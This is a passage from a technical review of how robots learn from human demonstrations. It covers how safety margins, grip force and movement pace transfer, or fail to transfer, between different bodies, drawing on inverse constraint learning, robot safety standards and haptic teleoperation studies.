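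Two of the original researchers have since revised their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely object that the first version was unfalsifiable as it stood, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They found the same difference in copying again, but only when the adult looked at the infants and spoke to them. Distraction by the blanket alone does not easily explain this, because the blanket was the same when she ignored them. They propose that infants treat an action shown to them as a lesson in how to use the object, and leave out the parts that the adult's circumstances explain. This account still requires infants to consider what else she could have done.

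No account fits all the results. When Gellén and Buttelmann repeated each demonstration in the 2017 study, copying over the full response period rose whether the adult's hands were free or occupied. None of the four accounts they compared had predicted this. Yet the 2002 finding is still cited without mention of the dispute. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026), a review of reasoning in dogs, presents it as established, next to a similar experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with her paw. They used their own paws when her mouth had been free, but their mouths when she had been carrying a ball.

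However the infants' behavior is explained, the experiment keeps the action the same while changing the options available. A robotics team could do the same by recording the woman's detour twice, once with the direct route open and once with a pile of books blocking it. A program that infers values should learn more about her concern for the man from the first recording.

### Why behaviour cloning leaves out the reason

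Behaviour cloning does not use this difference, because its loss has no term for the actions the demonstrator could have taken instead. If a woman who chose to move slowly and a woman with a stiff shoulder produced identical recordings, training on either would reward the same behaviour.

A cloned policy can copy the woman's slow pace without inferring why she moved slowly, so it cannot make the B3 mistake of inferring the opposite of what she values. As long as the robot has a similar body and works at the same table with the same man, copying her pace may be enough to protect him.

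A policy has to extend a pattern from the recordings to new situations, and several patterns may fit the recordings equally well. At the table, the woman slows down when the mug is near the man, which is also when it passes the sugar bowl and the movement is almost over. A policy that slows down at the sugar bowl would therefore have just as low a loss as one that slows down near the man. If he stands by the sink instead, only the second policy slows down for him, but training did not favour that policy over the first.

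More varied recordings would help. If the man sits in different places and the sugar bowl moves around, being near him becomes the best predictor of her pace. The policy may then slow down for people in places it has never seen. But it would still rely on how such scenes look, so it might not slow down for someone asleep under a blanket. Nothing in its training would preserve the slower pace if the data changed, either. When Li, Liu and Zhao sped up demonstrations to remove slack, the faster actions became the ones the policy was trained to copy.

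A program that infers values can score actions that nobody demonstrated. If it has learned that the woman values gentleness, it can apply that preference at the sink. This works only if the program can measure what she cares about. In Jonnavittula and Losey's experiments, the designers chose the features that the reward could depend on, and the learner inferred only how much weight to give each one. If none of those features describes the distance between the mug and the man, the learner cannot discover that the distance matters. Inverse constraint learning, which Qadri and colleagues studied, also depends on comparing what people did with what they could have done.

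## How a safe margin changes with the body

The woman keeps the mug about 30 cm from the man's forearm until the last part of the handover. At her speed, this leaves her enough room to stop if he moves his arm, but a robot may need more room. Inverse constraint learning infers forbidden states or actions from demonstrations that avoid them. Research on this method shows that a learned limit depends closely on the body that produced the data.

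### Inferring a limit from what people avoid

Inverse constraint learning usually starts with a reward function for the task, such as a higher score for delivering the mug sooner, and demonstrations that respect an unknown limit. It assumes that the demonstrators earned as much reward as the limit allowed, so if they could have taken a quicker route and never did, something on that route must be forbidden.

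*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion is standing on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The learning agent trains in a simulator without the lion, but it can still infer from the expert's detour that the lower bridge is off limits.

In the version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, the learning runs in rounds:

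1. With no states forbidden yet, the algorithm trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible.
2. It compares the states these policies visit with the states in the demonstrations, and fits a constraint that assigns a high cost to states that only the policies visit.
3. It trains the policies again, now keeping their cost under the new constraint below a threshold.
4. It repeats the second and third steps.

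Leaving out an average over earlier rounds, the second step chooses the constraint

ĉ = argmax_c (1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

Here K is the number of tasks, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k, πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's, and J(π, c) is the total cost that a policy π accumulates under constraint c. At the table, the first policy would carry the mug straight over the man's forearm. The woman never does this, so the space above his arm gets a high cost. The next policy might pass close to his elbow at full speed. She never does this either, so the forbidden region grows.

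More than one explanation can still fit the recordings, as with gentleness and the clean tablecloth. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents a method for choosing between them. It attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. The researchers tested it on carrying a tray without tilting the object on it more than 15°, then reused the learned constraint with other objects. They still had to choose which features counted as part of the task.

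### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the mug hitting the man's forearm. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every other state from which a given body has no guaranteed way to avoid that harm. A state includes speed as well as position, so a mug held still 10 cm from his arm is outside the tube, but one at the same distance may be inside it if it is moving towards him.

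For a mug moving straight at an arm that stays where it is, the edge of the tube is the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered at speed v during the reaction time t, and the second is the distance covered while braking with deceleration a. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Woman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
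| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration | 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance before braking starts | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Distance while braking | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.25 m | 0.60 m |

The woman and the robot have the same failure set, but a mug moving at 1 m/s, 40 cm from the man's arm, is outside her tube and inside the robot's.

Qadri and colleagues prove in two steps that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. They first show that safe demonstrations are not enough to tell the tube from the failure set. A demonstrator who must avoid the obstacle under any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, must also stay out of the tube, because once inside it she could no longer be sure of avoiding the obstacle. Anyone who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. Requiring her to stay out of the tube therefore allows the same behaviour,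 and has the same best policies, as requiring her to avoid the failure set under any disturbance.

The other step concerns the classifier that separates the learner's states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit that state. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and acts partly at random, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The demonstrator also acts partly at random, but visits only states outside the tube. The score is therefore finite outside the tube and infinite inside it, and the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

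This requires a perfect solver and a demonstrator who covers every safe state. Demonstrations of many tasks make that coverage more realistic. A few dozen recordings of one handover would leave large gaps, and places the woman had no reason to visit could look forbidden too.

To test whether the result holds approximately in practice, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car driving around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The car had a basic forward speed of 0.6. Its controller could adjust speed and turning by up to 1.5 each in either direction in the agile model, and by up to 0.7 in the non-agile model. A disturbance could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The demonstrators were trained policies that knew where the obstacle was. The training sets for the two models contained roughly 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and a separate numerical solver calculated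 the true tubes.

The learned regions resembled the true tubes, including the larger one for the non-agile car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations covered poorly.

The control limits explain the difference. Suppose each car is heading straight for the obstacle and the disturbance is pushing it forward. The agile car can back away at a speed of 0.3, because 0.6 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.3. The non-agile car keeps moving forward at 0.5, because 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.5, so it has to turn, which takes room. The cars in this model have no momentum, but a real robot arm does, and its braking distance would make the tube even larger.

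### When the robot plans its own route

In the transfer that Qadri and colleagues analyse, a learned constraint errs only towards caution. The new robot plans its own route around the forbidden region, which contains the whole failure set, so a route that stays outside the region also avoids the harm.

When the demonstrator is extremely agile, the learned region is almost the same as the failure set. A less agile robot then adds the margin it needs and ends up about as cautious as it should be.

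The situation at the table is closer to another of their cases, a moderately agile demonstrator and a sluggish robot. The woman's tube is too small for the robot, but the robot adds its own margin to hers instead of driving up to the tube's edge and then trying to stop. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.50 m before its brakes act, and it must still be outside her 0.25 m region when they do. It has to start reacting 0.75 m from the man's arm, although 0.60 m would be enough.

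At worst, the combined margins block every route and the planner finds no solution. The robot then fails to deliver the mug, but it hurts no one. This part of the analysis is a mathematical argument rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the robot's model of its own dynamics is right.

### When the robot copies the margin

If the robot copies the woman's path, as it does in behaviour cloning and retargeting, the argument no longer shows that the man is safe. Neither method calculates whether the robot can stop within the 30 cm gap that it reproduces.

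With the numbers in the table, the woman can stop with 5 cm to spare. The robot needs 0.60 m, twice the copied margin of 0.30 m. It covers 0.50 m during its reaction time, so it would reach the man's arm before it began to brake, and the mug would hit him at the full 1 m/s. To stop within 0.30 m, the robot would have to move at no more than about 0.54 m/s. Speeding up the policy would make the shortfall worse.

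Replanning fails for a different reason if the failure set changes. In the car experiments, touching the same obstacle counts as failure for both models. At the table, whether a touch is harmful depends on what is doing the touching. Kinetic energy, ½mv², gives a rough idea of the difference. If the woman's moving arm and the mug have an effective mass of 3 kg, they carry 1.5 joules at 1 m/s. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 2 m/s carries 20 joules, more than 13 times as much. Hardness matters too, because a metal edge concentrates the force on a smaller area than the side of a hand does.

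The woman may therefore brush against the man's sleeve in several recordings without hurting him. An algorithm that learned her failure set perfectly would classify that contact as safe, so a robot could plan a route that includes it. That route would injure him even though it satisfies the learned constraint. Qadri and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it relies on both bodies having the same failure set.

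### Why earlier tests found that constraints transfer

Some earlier studies reported that learned constraints carry over to different bodies. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from the Ant, a simulated walking robot, and used it to train two other agents, an Ant with two legs disabled and the Point robot, which was rewarded for moving in a circle. Both performed as well as the expert. Two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they were so restrictive that the agents did their tasks badly.

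In these tests, the constraint barred the Ant and the other two agents from any position where x was below −3, so the boundary was the same whatever the robot's body. For the transfer to the Point robot, the researchers retrained the constraint using only the x and y coordinates, because the Ant's other measurements have no counterpart on the Point. Without speed as an input, the constraint could not represent a margin that grows as the robot moves faster.

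In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated the transfer with their own method and got slightly better results. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks use relatively simple constraints, often on location, and call for harder ones.

The problem is hard to see in tests on agile systems, even when the constraint does concern a collision. If a simulated robot can turn or stop almost instantly, its tube is hardly larger than the obstacle. An algorithm that recovers the tube then appears to have recovered the obstacle, and the result seems to apply to any body. Qadri and colleagues say that such systems are common in this literature and have encouraged this belief.

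Both earlier papers justify transfer with traffic rules, which apply to every vehicle. A speed limit of 50 km/h is the same for a lorry and a bicycle, but the safe gap to the vehicle in front depends on each vehicle's brakes. The tests therefore support transferring limits that are fixed in the world, but they provide little evidence about the margins a body needs to stop.

### Recovering the hazard itself

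If the algorithm could separate the hazard from the demonstrator's stopping ability, each robot could add its own margin to the hazard alone. As future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several bodies and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. These states should closely approximate the failure set if some of the bodies are agile enough to get near it.

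They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. At the table, one candidate is the gap divided by the body's stopping distance. The woman's ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which would give the robot a margin of 0.72 m. But this scaling makes sense only if she chose the gap to leave herself room to stop. If she keeps 30 cm away out of politeness, multiplying her ratio by the robot's stopping distance has no clear meaning.

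In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume that the demonstrator's dynamics, control limits and objective are known. Their method generates routes that the same body could have followed and that score better on that objective. The demonstrator would have preferred any of these routes if it were safe, so each must pass through at least one unsafe state. In a 5-by-5 grid, there are more than 33 million possible sets of unsafe cells. Four safe demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the better-scoring routes left three.

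The method can also identify cells that are unsafe in every remaining explanation. With fine enough steps, these cells lie inside the real hazard, not just in the demonstrator's tube. But the method misses many unsafe cells. In discrete time, it can at best identify an outer shell of the hazard, as thick as the distance the system can cover in one step. Along long straight edges it may learn nothing, because no shorter route there passes through only one unsafe state. A robot that avoided only the identified cells could drive into an unmarked part of the hazard.

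Even an exactly recovered constraint may be wrong for a different robot. In another test, Chou and colleagues used one demonstration to recover the steepest slope a mobile robot could cross without slipping. A robot with smoother wheels might slip on a gentler slope. Knowing the first robot's dynamics does not help, because slipping is part of the failure set, which has changed for the second robot.

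### Safety limits for each robot

The main practical response is to share what robots can learn from one another about objects and tasks, but calculate safety limits separately for each body. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses a shared model to predict the outcome of each candidate action and rank the candidates. A separate safety module, called a shield, then rejects any that break fixed rules for that robot. The rules cover, for example, joint limits, balance and collisions with the robot's actual outline. One rule requires that the robot still be able to stop safely after the part of the plan it is about to carry out, so the shield calculates a stopping margin for the new body instead of copying one.

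If no candidate passes, the robot stops. It can then back up, look for another plan or call a human operator. In simulation, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield without the learned ranking. Even with the shield, the collision rate was 7% when the robot picked at random from the accepted candidates.

Zhong and colleagues exclude unmodelled loads, sensor blind spots and non-rigid obstacles from their guarantee. The handover could involve all three: a full mug, a hand hidden behind the sugar bowl and a soft forearm. An emergency stop that keeps the mug away from the man's arm could still throw coffee over the arm. Under a steady deceleration of 5 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts by about 27°, since the tangent of the angle is the deceleration divided by gravity. Zhong and colleagues used no real robot in their tests and have not yet done a planned comparison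 across several bodies.

*SafeMimic* is one of the few papers to measure safety when a robot adapts human motion. A mobile robot watched a person perform household tasks, such as loading an oven, and then tried them itself. A human monitor judged 13.4% of its actions unsafe when it executed the human motion directly, and 0.6% when it used the full system. That system predicts failures using models trained in simulation, and tries other motions or grasps near the human ones. In one task, the person's grasp on a saucepan would have made the robot's arm hit the sink, so the robot switched to a grasp from above.

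Errors in tracking the person also caused failures, so the 13.4% does not measure only what changes with the body. The safety checks alone did not solve the task. Direct execution completed none of the seven tasks, while the full system completed each in at least 40% of attempts. The types of failure the researchers listed in advance included collisions of the arm or base, joint limits, excessive force, a lost grasp and dropped objects, but not burns. The robot can often undo a mistake by reversing its last movement, but it cannot recover spilled coffee this way.

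*Human2Any* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the human's arm movements. It learns from video how one object moves relative to another, such as a cup tilting over a bowl. For each robot, it then adds a suitable grasp and searches for a full motion that is within the robot's reach and avoids collisions with anything in the scene. A table-mounted arm succeeded in 24 of 30 real trials without any real-world robot training data. A humanoid with very different joints succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on one task and 7 of 10 on another.

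This avoids copying a margin that is wrong for the robot, but it can also discard the demonstrator's caution. The system keeps only the end of each recorded interaction, typically the last 15 to 20 cm. The woman's detour around the man's forearm happens earlier, so it would probably be cut. The planner would still avoid his arm as an obstacle, but it would have no information from her recording that an arm needs more room than a sugar bowl. The current version also cannot detect a failure and replan while moving, so it would not respond if he reached forward.

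Other teams apply the robot's limits during recording. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) mounts a phone on a hand-held gripper. The phone checks sixty times a second whether the target robot could reach the same position, move its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. If not, a virtual robot arm on the screen turns red and the phone vibrates. This feedback made recordings easier to replay on the robot, especially for tossing objects. But like UMI's filter, these checks do not detect people, so they let through any dangerous motion that the robot can follow.

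### Contact limits in robot standards

Industrial safety standards set limits that take people into account. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, is a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of its content. Two of the standards' approaches apply directly to the handover. One keeps the robot far enough away to stop in time, and the other limits how hard it can hit someone.

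The required distance includes the person's movement as well as the robot's. If the system does not measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s towards the robot. The robot in the table takes 0.7 s to stop, during which the man could cover 1.12 m. The robot itself travels 0.60 m while stopping, so the required distance at 1 m/s is 1.72 m, before any allowance for sensor errors. That is too far away to pass him a mug, so the robot has to slow down and, near the end, rely on the contact limits.

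These limits differ by body region and are based on when contact starts to hurt. For the forearm, ISO/TS 15066 allows a force of 160 newtons if the arm is trapped and twice that in a brief impact. It models the impact as a collision with a spring:

E = F²/(2k) = ½μv², where μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, v is the relative speed, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body region and the robot. For a forearm with a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 2 kg, the limit is about 1.3 joules. A 3 kg robot arm moving at 1 m/s would stay within this limit, transferring 0.6 joules, but a 10 kg arm at 2 m/s would exceed it, transferring 3.3 joules. Both transfers are well below the arms' total kinetic energy because the man's forearm is free to move away. If it were pinned against the table, the lower limit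 for trapped body parts would apply.

A team can therefore calculate a speed limit for each robot without knowing how fast the demonstrator moved. But ISO 10218 is written for industrial settings, and the man may be sitting in a kitchen. The contact limits also cover only force and pressure, so a bump of 0.6 joules would be acceptable for his forearm but could still spill a full mug of hot coffee on it.

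## Gentleness and the sense of touch

Suppose the woman passes the coffee in a paper cup instead of a mug. If she holds the cup too loosely, it slips, and if she squeezes too hard, it buckles. Either way, hot coffee could spill on the man, so her grip has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. She manages this mostly by touch, and many recordings don't include touch.

### How people set their grip

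An object slips when the force pulling it along the skin, called the load force, exceeds what friction can hold. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the usual formula for the smallest grip force that prevents this:

G_min = L / μ

L is the load force and μ is the coefficient of friction between the skin and the object. A 300-gram cup of coffee weighs about 3 newtons. If the woman's thumb and fingers each carry half, L is 1.5 newtons. With μ at 0.5, she has to press with at least 3 newtons on each side. If water on the cup halves μ, she needs at least 6.

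People grip slightly harder than the minimum. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts this safety margin at 10% to 20%, depending on how unpredictable the forces are, though some estimates reach 40%. With a 10% to 20% margin, the woman presses the dry cup with 3.3 to 3.6 newtons. Keeping the margin low spares her muscles, protects fragile objects and makes it easier to turn an object in the hand.

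People start adjusting their grip to an object's surface about 0.1 seconds after contact, using signals from receptors in the fingertips. If the object begins to slip, the fingers tighten automatically within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, and the firmer grip then persists. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people holding an object stationary tightened their grip when its surface became more slippery, but did not systematically loosen it when the surface became less slippery. A firm grip in a recording may therefore be a response to a slip several seconds earlier, and a policy that receives only the current image has no information about that slip.

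When people lose their sense of touch, they squeeze too hard. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* describes this effect in people with anaesthetised fingers, and a milder version in people wearing gloves. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) compares teleoperation to working with numb fingertips, because even operators who feel the overall force do not feel where and how the robot's finger touches the object.

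The grip force needed also depends on the material of the fingers. A robot with rubber pads and a friction coefficient of 1 needs only 1.5 newtons to hold the dry cup. With hard plastic fingers and a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 7.5 newtons, so it would drop the cup if it copied the woman's force exactly.

### One path, many forces

A hand that presses on a hard surface stops moving, but its force can keep rising. *HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot holding an eraser against a whiteboard. Its hand stops at the board, while the position the operator commands continues past the board's surface. The camera image and the measured position barely change between a light press and a hard one.

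If the robot's controller behaves like a spring, the force is

F = K · (x_commanded − x_actual)

where K is the stiffness. With K at 1,000 newtons per metre, a command that lies 1 cm behind the surface produces 10 newtons. But if a team trains the robot on the measured path of a human hand, the command lies on the surface itself and the robot hardly presses at all.

Avdiu and colleagues tested this on a real robot. Their hand-held gripper, RUMI, can measure force at the fingertips. They trained one policy on the recorded path and another on the same path shifted by the measured force divided by K. The robot pushed a gear fully into place in 20 of 20 attempts with the shifted path, but in only 7 of 20 with the original. It succeeded at wiping a whiteboard in 16 of 20 attempts with the shifted path and 7 of 20 with the original.

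Position control can also make a robot press too hard. Suppose the man's forearm, braced against the table, blocks the last 2 cm of the robot's path. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot would press on it with 20 newtons. A stiffer robot, at 10,000 newtons per metre, would press with 200 newtons, which is above the 160 that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a trapped forearm. Both robots would be following the same path, but the woman would have stopped as soon as she felt his arm.

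A blocked arm can also be dangerous when it comes free. *FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators without force feedback often moved the leader arm far ahead of a follower arm that was pressing on something. When the follower lost contact, its controller drove it to catch up at once, and the arm exceeded its speed limits.

### The light-bulb experiment

The clearest evidence on gentleness comes from the light-bulb simulation, in which RUMI served as a remote control. Operators packed both the bulb and a much heavier transformer block. They could open and close RUMI freely until the simulated gripper touched an object. A small motor then locked RUMI's fingers, so that the operator felt something solid. RUMI measured any further squeeze and sent it to the gripper as a force command, multiplied by 1.5 to reduce strain on the operator's hand.

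Avdiu and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations and trained a policy on them. They trained a second policy on demonstrations that operators recorded with the lock disabled. These operators had to judge the grip by eye, and the force depended on how far past the object's surface they tried to close the gripper. The researchers ran each policy 100 times per object, with the 10-newton limit for the bulb.

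| | Mean force in demonstrations | Mean force in policy runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb, with feedback | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94% |
| Bulb, without feedback | 18.46 N | Not reported | 0% |
| Transformer, with feedback | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97% |
| Transformer, without feedback | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99% |

With feedback, operators squeezed the transformer four times as hard as the bulb. Without it, they used similar forces for both objects and squeezed the bulb slightly harder. The policies reproduced these patterns, but gripped 4% to 14% less firmly than the operators in the three cases with reported figures. A lighter grip is safer for a bulb but makes dropping a heavy object more likely.

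The transformer results are less favourable to feedback. Avdiu and colleagues describe the lower force applied without feedback as less appropriate for the task, yet it held the block in 99 of 100 runs. If they had tested only the transformer and counted only successes, they would have had no reason to prefer the device with feedback.

Disabling the lock also replaced force control with position control, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from feeling the contact. The simulation may also exaggerate the danger of bad demonstrations. An operator would hear a real bulb break, and the team would probably discard the recording, although bruised fruit or a sore wrist is easier to miss.

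### What other touch experiments measured

HapticWorld is a simulator that Peng and colleagues trained on recordings of a real robot. It predicts the next camera image and the torque at each of the robot's joints, and motors in the operator's control arm reproduce that torque. The researchers could switch off this feedback while still recording the predicted torques, which separated the effect of feeling a force from that of recording it. Policies trained on demonstrations with feedback succeeded in 54 of 60 trials on a real robot, compared with 25 of 60 for those trained on demonstrations without it. Both sets of demonstrations contained force data, but operators who could not feel the contact had pressed either too lightly or too hard.

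Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, also switched only the feedback on and off, keeping the device, operator and task the same. They found that feedback made the demonstrations more consistent.

*ACE-F* (Yan, Fu et al., 2025) describes a foldable control arm that gives users force feedback without a force sensor, by estimating the force from the gap between the robot's commanded and actual positions. The paper compares the arm with Gello, a device without force feedback, in a simulated mopping task. The average force on the table was 15% lower with ACE-F when users mopped from left to right, and 9% lower when they mopped forwards and backwards. But peak forces with ACE-F were still 4.6 and 7.2 times the average, compared with 7.2 and 9.7 times for Gello, and a brief peak is enough to break something. The two devices also differ in how they control the robot, so feedback may not explain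 the whole improvement.

Kota and colleagues worked with operators who already felt the overall force through the control arm, and added a display with 32 tiny inflatable domes that reproduced the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip. In a task that involved rolling a peg without seeing it, the display cut the average time by 33% and brought the movements closer to those of a bare finger.

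| Study | Comparison | Force results | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avdiu and colleagues | RUMI with and without contact feedback | Grip force in demonstrations and policies, with a limit for the bulb | Policy success |
| Yan and colleagues | ACE-F and Gello | Force on the table in simulated mopping | Speed and success in other tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | Leader arm with force feedback and a passive one | None | 64.7% higher completion rate, 37.4% less time |
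| Kota and colleagues | Four levels of fingertip detail | None | Speed, natural movement and policy success |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulator with feedback on and off | Torque recorded, but no safety limit | Speed of data collection and policy success |

Success rates reflect gentleness only when rough handling makes the task fail. One task in FACTR is to put a soft fruit in a bowl, and the success criterion does not cover bruising. Peng and colleagues found that feedback helped least with opening a microwave, where gripping the handle too hard carries little penalty. RUMI's result does have some support from work cited by Kota and colleagues, in which feedback from a device called HapCompass made the forces in demonstrations smaller and more consistent. The resulting policies also applied less force.

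### Contacts missing from the data

Recording force can restore the limit for the object in the robot's grip, but only if the policy uses the force data. Force readings stay near zero for much of a recording, so policies tend to rely on images instead. In Liu and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects, policies that used only images succeeded 21.3% of the time, and adding force raised this to 61.2%. Also blurring the images early in training, so that the policy had to rely more on force, raised it to 87.5%.

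Chen and colleagues likewise found that the way a policy uses touch matters. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations to insert keys and plugs. A policy that received touch readings only as an extra input succeeded in 46% of attempts. Their full system, which also uses sudden changes in touch to correct the next quarter second of planned movement, succeeded in 90.7%. Without that correction, the rate fell to 66.7%.

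Force data are less useful for contacts that the demonstrator avoided. With suitable sensors, the woman's recordings would include the weight of the cup, her squeeze and the man's pull as he takes it, but not the cup pressing into his chest, because she never lets that happen. Behaviour cloning would therefore have no example of how to respond to that contact.

A policy can sometimes cope with a new event if its sensor readings resemble familiar ones. Liu and colleagues knocked boxes out of the robot's arms after it had lifted them. With unfamiliar boxes, the policy trained with their blurring method recovered in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 4 of 30 for the policy that used only images. They attribute this to the torque readings returning to their pre-lift values, which the demonstrations had covered.

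An Ethernet plug needs steady pressure to click past its latch, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, rising force can mean either progress or a harmful jam. This ambiguity could be dangerous when a robot touches a person, because a policy that has learned to push through the latch's resistance might also push against a hand that blocks the socket.

Sensor location also matters. Force sensors in the fingertips cannot detect the robot's elbow hitting the man's shoulder, while torque sensors in the joints may. RUMI's operators felt the squeeze of the simulated gripper but had no feedback about outside forces, such as those from the bulb knocking against the side of the box.

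A team could record harmful contacts deliberately, for example with a padded dummy in the man's chair. A simulator such as HapticWorld would let operators practise them without hurting anyone, but it must still be trained on recordings of similar contacts. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not reproduce fast events such as impacts well, and these are among the contacts most likely to hurt someone.

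### Controllers that limit force

A force-regulating controller can respond to excessive force without an example of that contact in the training data. Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, describe a controller that adjusts the commands of an operator or a policy before they reach the robot. In its simplest form, it calculates how far the measured force f exceeds a limit:

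e = max(0, f − f_max)

When a robot picks up a playing card, f_max is 3 newtons. If the fingertip presses on the table with 2 newtons, e is zero and the command stays the same. If it presses with 5 newtons, e is 2 newtons and the finger backs away from the table.

In teleoperated trials, this reduced the share of time spent above the force limit from 13.0% under stiff control to 5.9%. Operators picked up the card about as often as they did under stiff control (93.8% of trials compared with 90.9%). Yuan and colleagues also tried a controller that yielded equally in all directions. Force exceeded the limit 7.4% of the time, but the success rate dropped to 37.5%, because a robot that yields to every force has trouble with tasks that require pressure.

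Demonstrations recorded with the controller contain both the operator's original command and the corrected one, and what a policy learns depends on which one it is trained on. When Yuan and colleagues trained a policy on the original commands, it never lifted the card, even with the controller running. A policy trained on the corrected commands lifted the card more often than one trained on data from stiff control, which lifted it 56% of the time.

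However, for each task, engineers have to choose the force limits and the directions in which the robot yields. When the robot cuts paper with a utility knife, the arm yields to sideways forces and to excessive pressure against the table. It does not yield along the cut, because the blade has to keep moving through the paper. If someone's finger were in the way, the controller would keep pushing the blade forward, and another safety system would have to stop the arm.

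## Pace, effort and fatigue

The woman takes 1.5 seconds to move the mug 80 cm across the table. Accuracy, energy and tiredness affect how fast people move, but only some of the resulting slowness protects the man. Recording the demonstration also changes its pace, and several recent methods deliberately remove the slowness to make robots faster.

### What sets a person's pace

People slow down when they have to be accurate. Guiard and Olafsdottir (2011), in *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty*, describe Fitts's law as a rule of thumb for how long people under time pressure take to reach a target. In its original form, the law is

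MT = a + b · log₂(2D / W)

MT is movement time, D is the distance to the target's centre and W is the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, measured in bits. The constants a and b depend on the person and on the limb or device, according to *Trajectory formation principles are the same after mild or moderate stroke*.

Suppose the mug must arrive in a zone 5 cm wide in front of the man's fingers. The index of difficulty is log₂(160/5) = 5 bits. If a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit (illustrative values), the predicted time is 0.1 + 5 × 0.15 = 0.85 seconds. Halving the width of the zone adds one bit, which raises the predicted time to 1 second.

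The law describes people moving as fast as they can, so 0.85 seconds is roughly the least time the woman needs for an accurate pass. She may be taking the extra 0.65 seconds to keep the coffee from spilling, to be careful around the man's forearm or to save effort.

The part of a demonstrator's pace that comes from the need for accuracy may not suit a robot, because the constants in Fitts's law change with the equipment. *Unifying Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off and Cost-Benefit Trade-Off in Human Reaching Movements* found that the law fitted reaching movements well, with r² above 0.9. In *The Investigation of Laparoscopic Instrument Movement Control and Learning Effect*, people moving a surgical instrument needed about a quarter of a second more for each extra bit of difficulty, but a variant of the law fitted their times poorly (r² = 0.40).

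Energy also matters. Bruening, Courter and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, measured the breathing of eight people who made 10 cm reaches at set speeds, with up to 9.1 kg added at the hand. The energy per reach, in joules, came to about

E = 98t + 0.86 · m^0.83 / t^4.83

where t is the duration in seconds and m is the effective mass of the arm and load in kilograms. Slow reaches are costly because the body keeps using energy throughout, which the first term captures. The second term makes fast reaches costly. Without added mass, the cheapest reach took 0.66 seconds.

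When people chose their own speed, they took 0.78 seconds, or 0.90 with 3.64 kg added. The load slowed them about as much as expected if they were saving energy, but they always moved more slowly than the most energy-efficient speed. A model that also accounted for accuracy and time matched their choices much better, although the researchers fitted one of its parameters to those same choices. Body size seems to matter less. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, neither arm length nor body mass significantly explained why some of 38 people moved faster than others.

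Fatigue acts over minutes and hours. A tired person may slow down, take lighter loads or stop for a while.

These causes protect different people. Slowing down for accuracy protects the man if a miss would spill coffee in his lap, but nobody if the target is a coaster on an empty table. Saving energy is for the woman's benefit, though it can help the man by accident. The loaded reaches took 16% longer, which lowers the kinetic energy by about a quarter for a given mass and path. Resting spares her muscles, and also protects him if a tired hand is more likely to drop the mug.

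A robot does not tire, so its developers have little reason to keep a pace that saved a person effort. If they increase the pace, they also remove the protection that the slower pace happened to provide.

### What recordings do to pace

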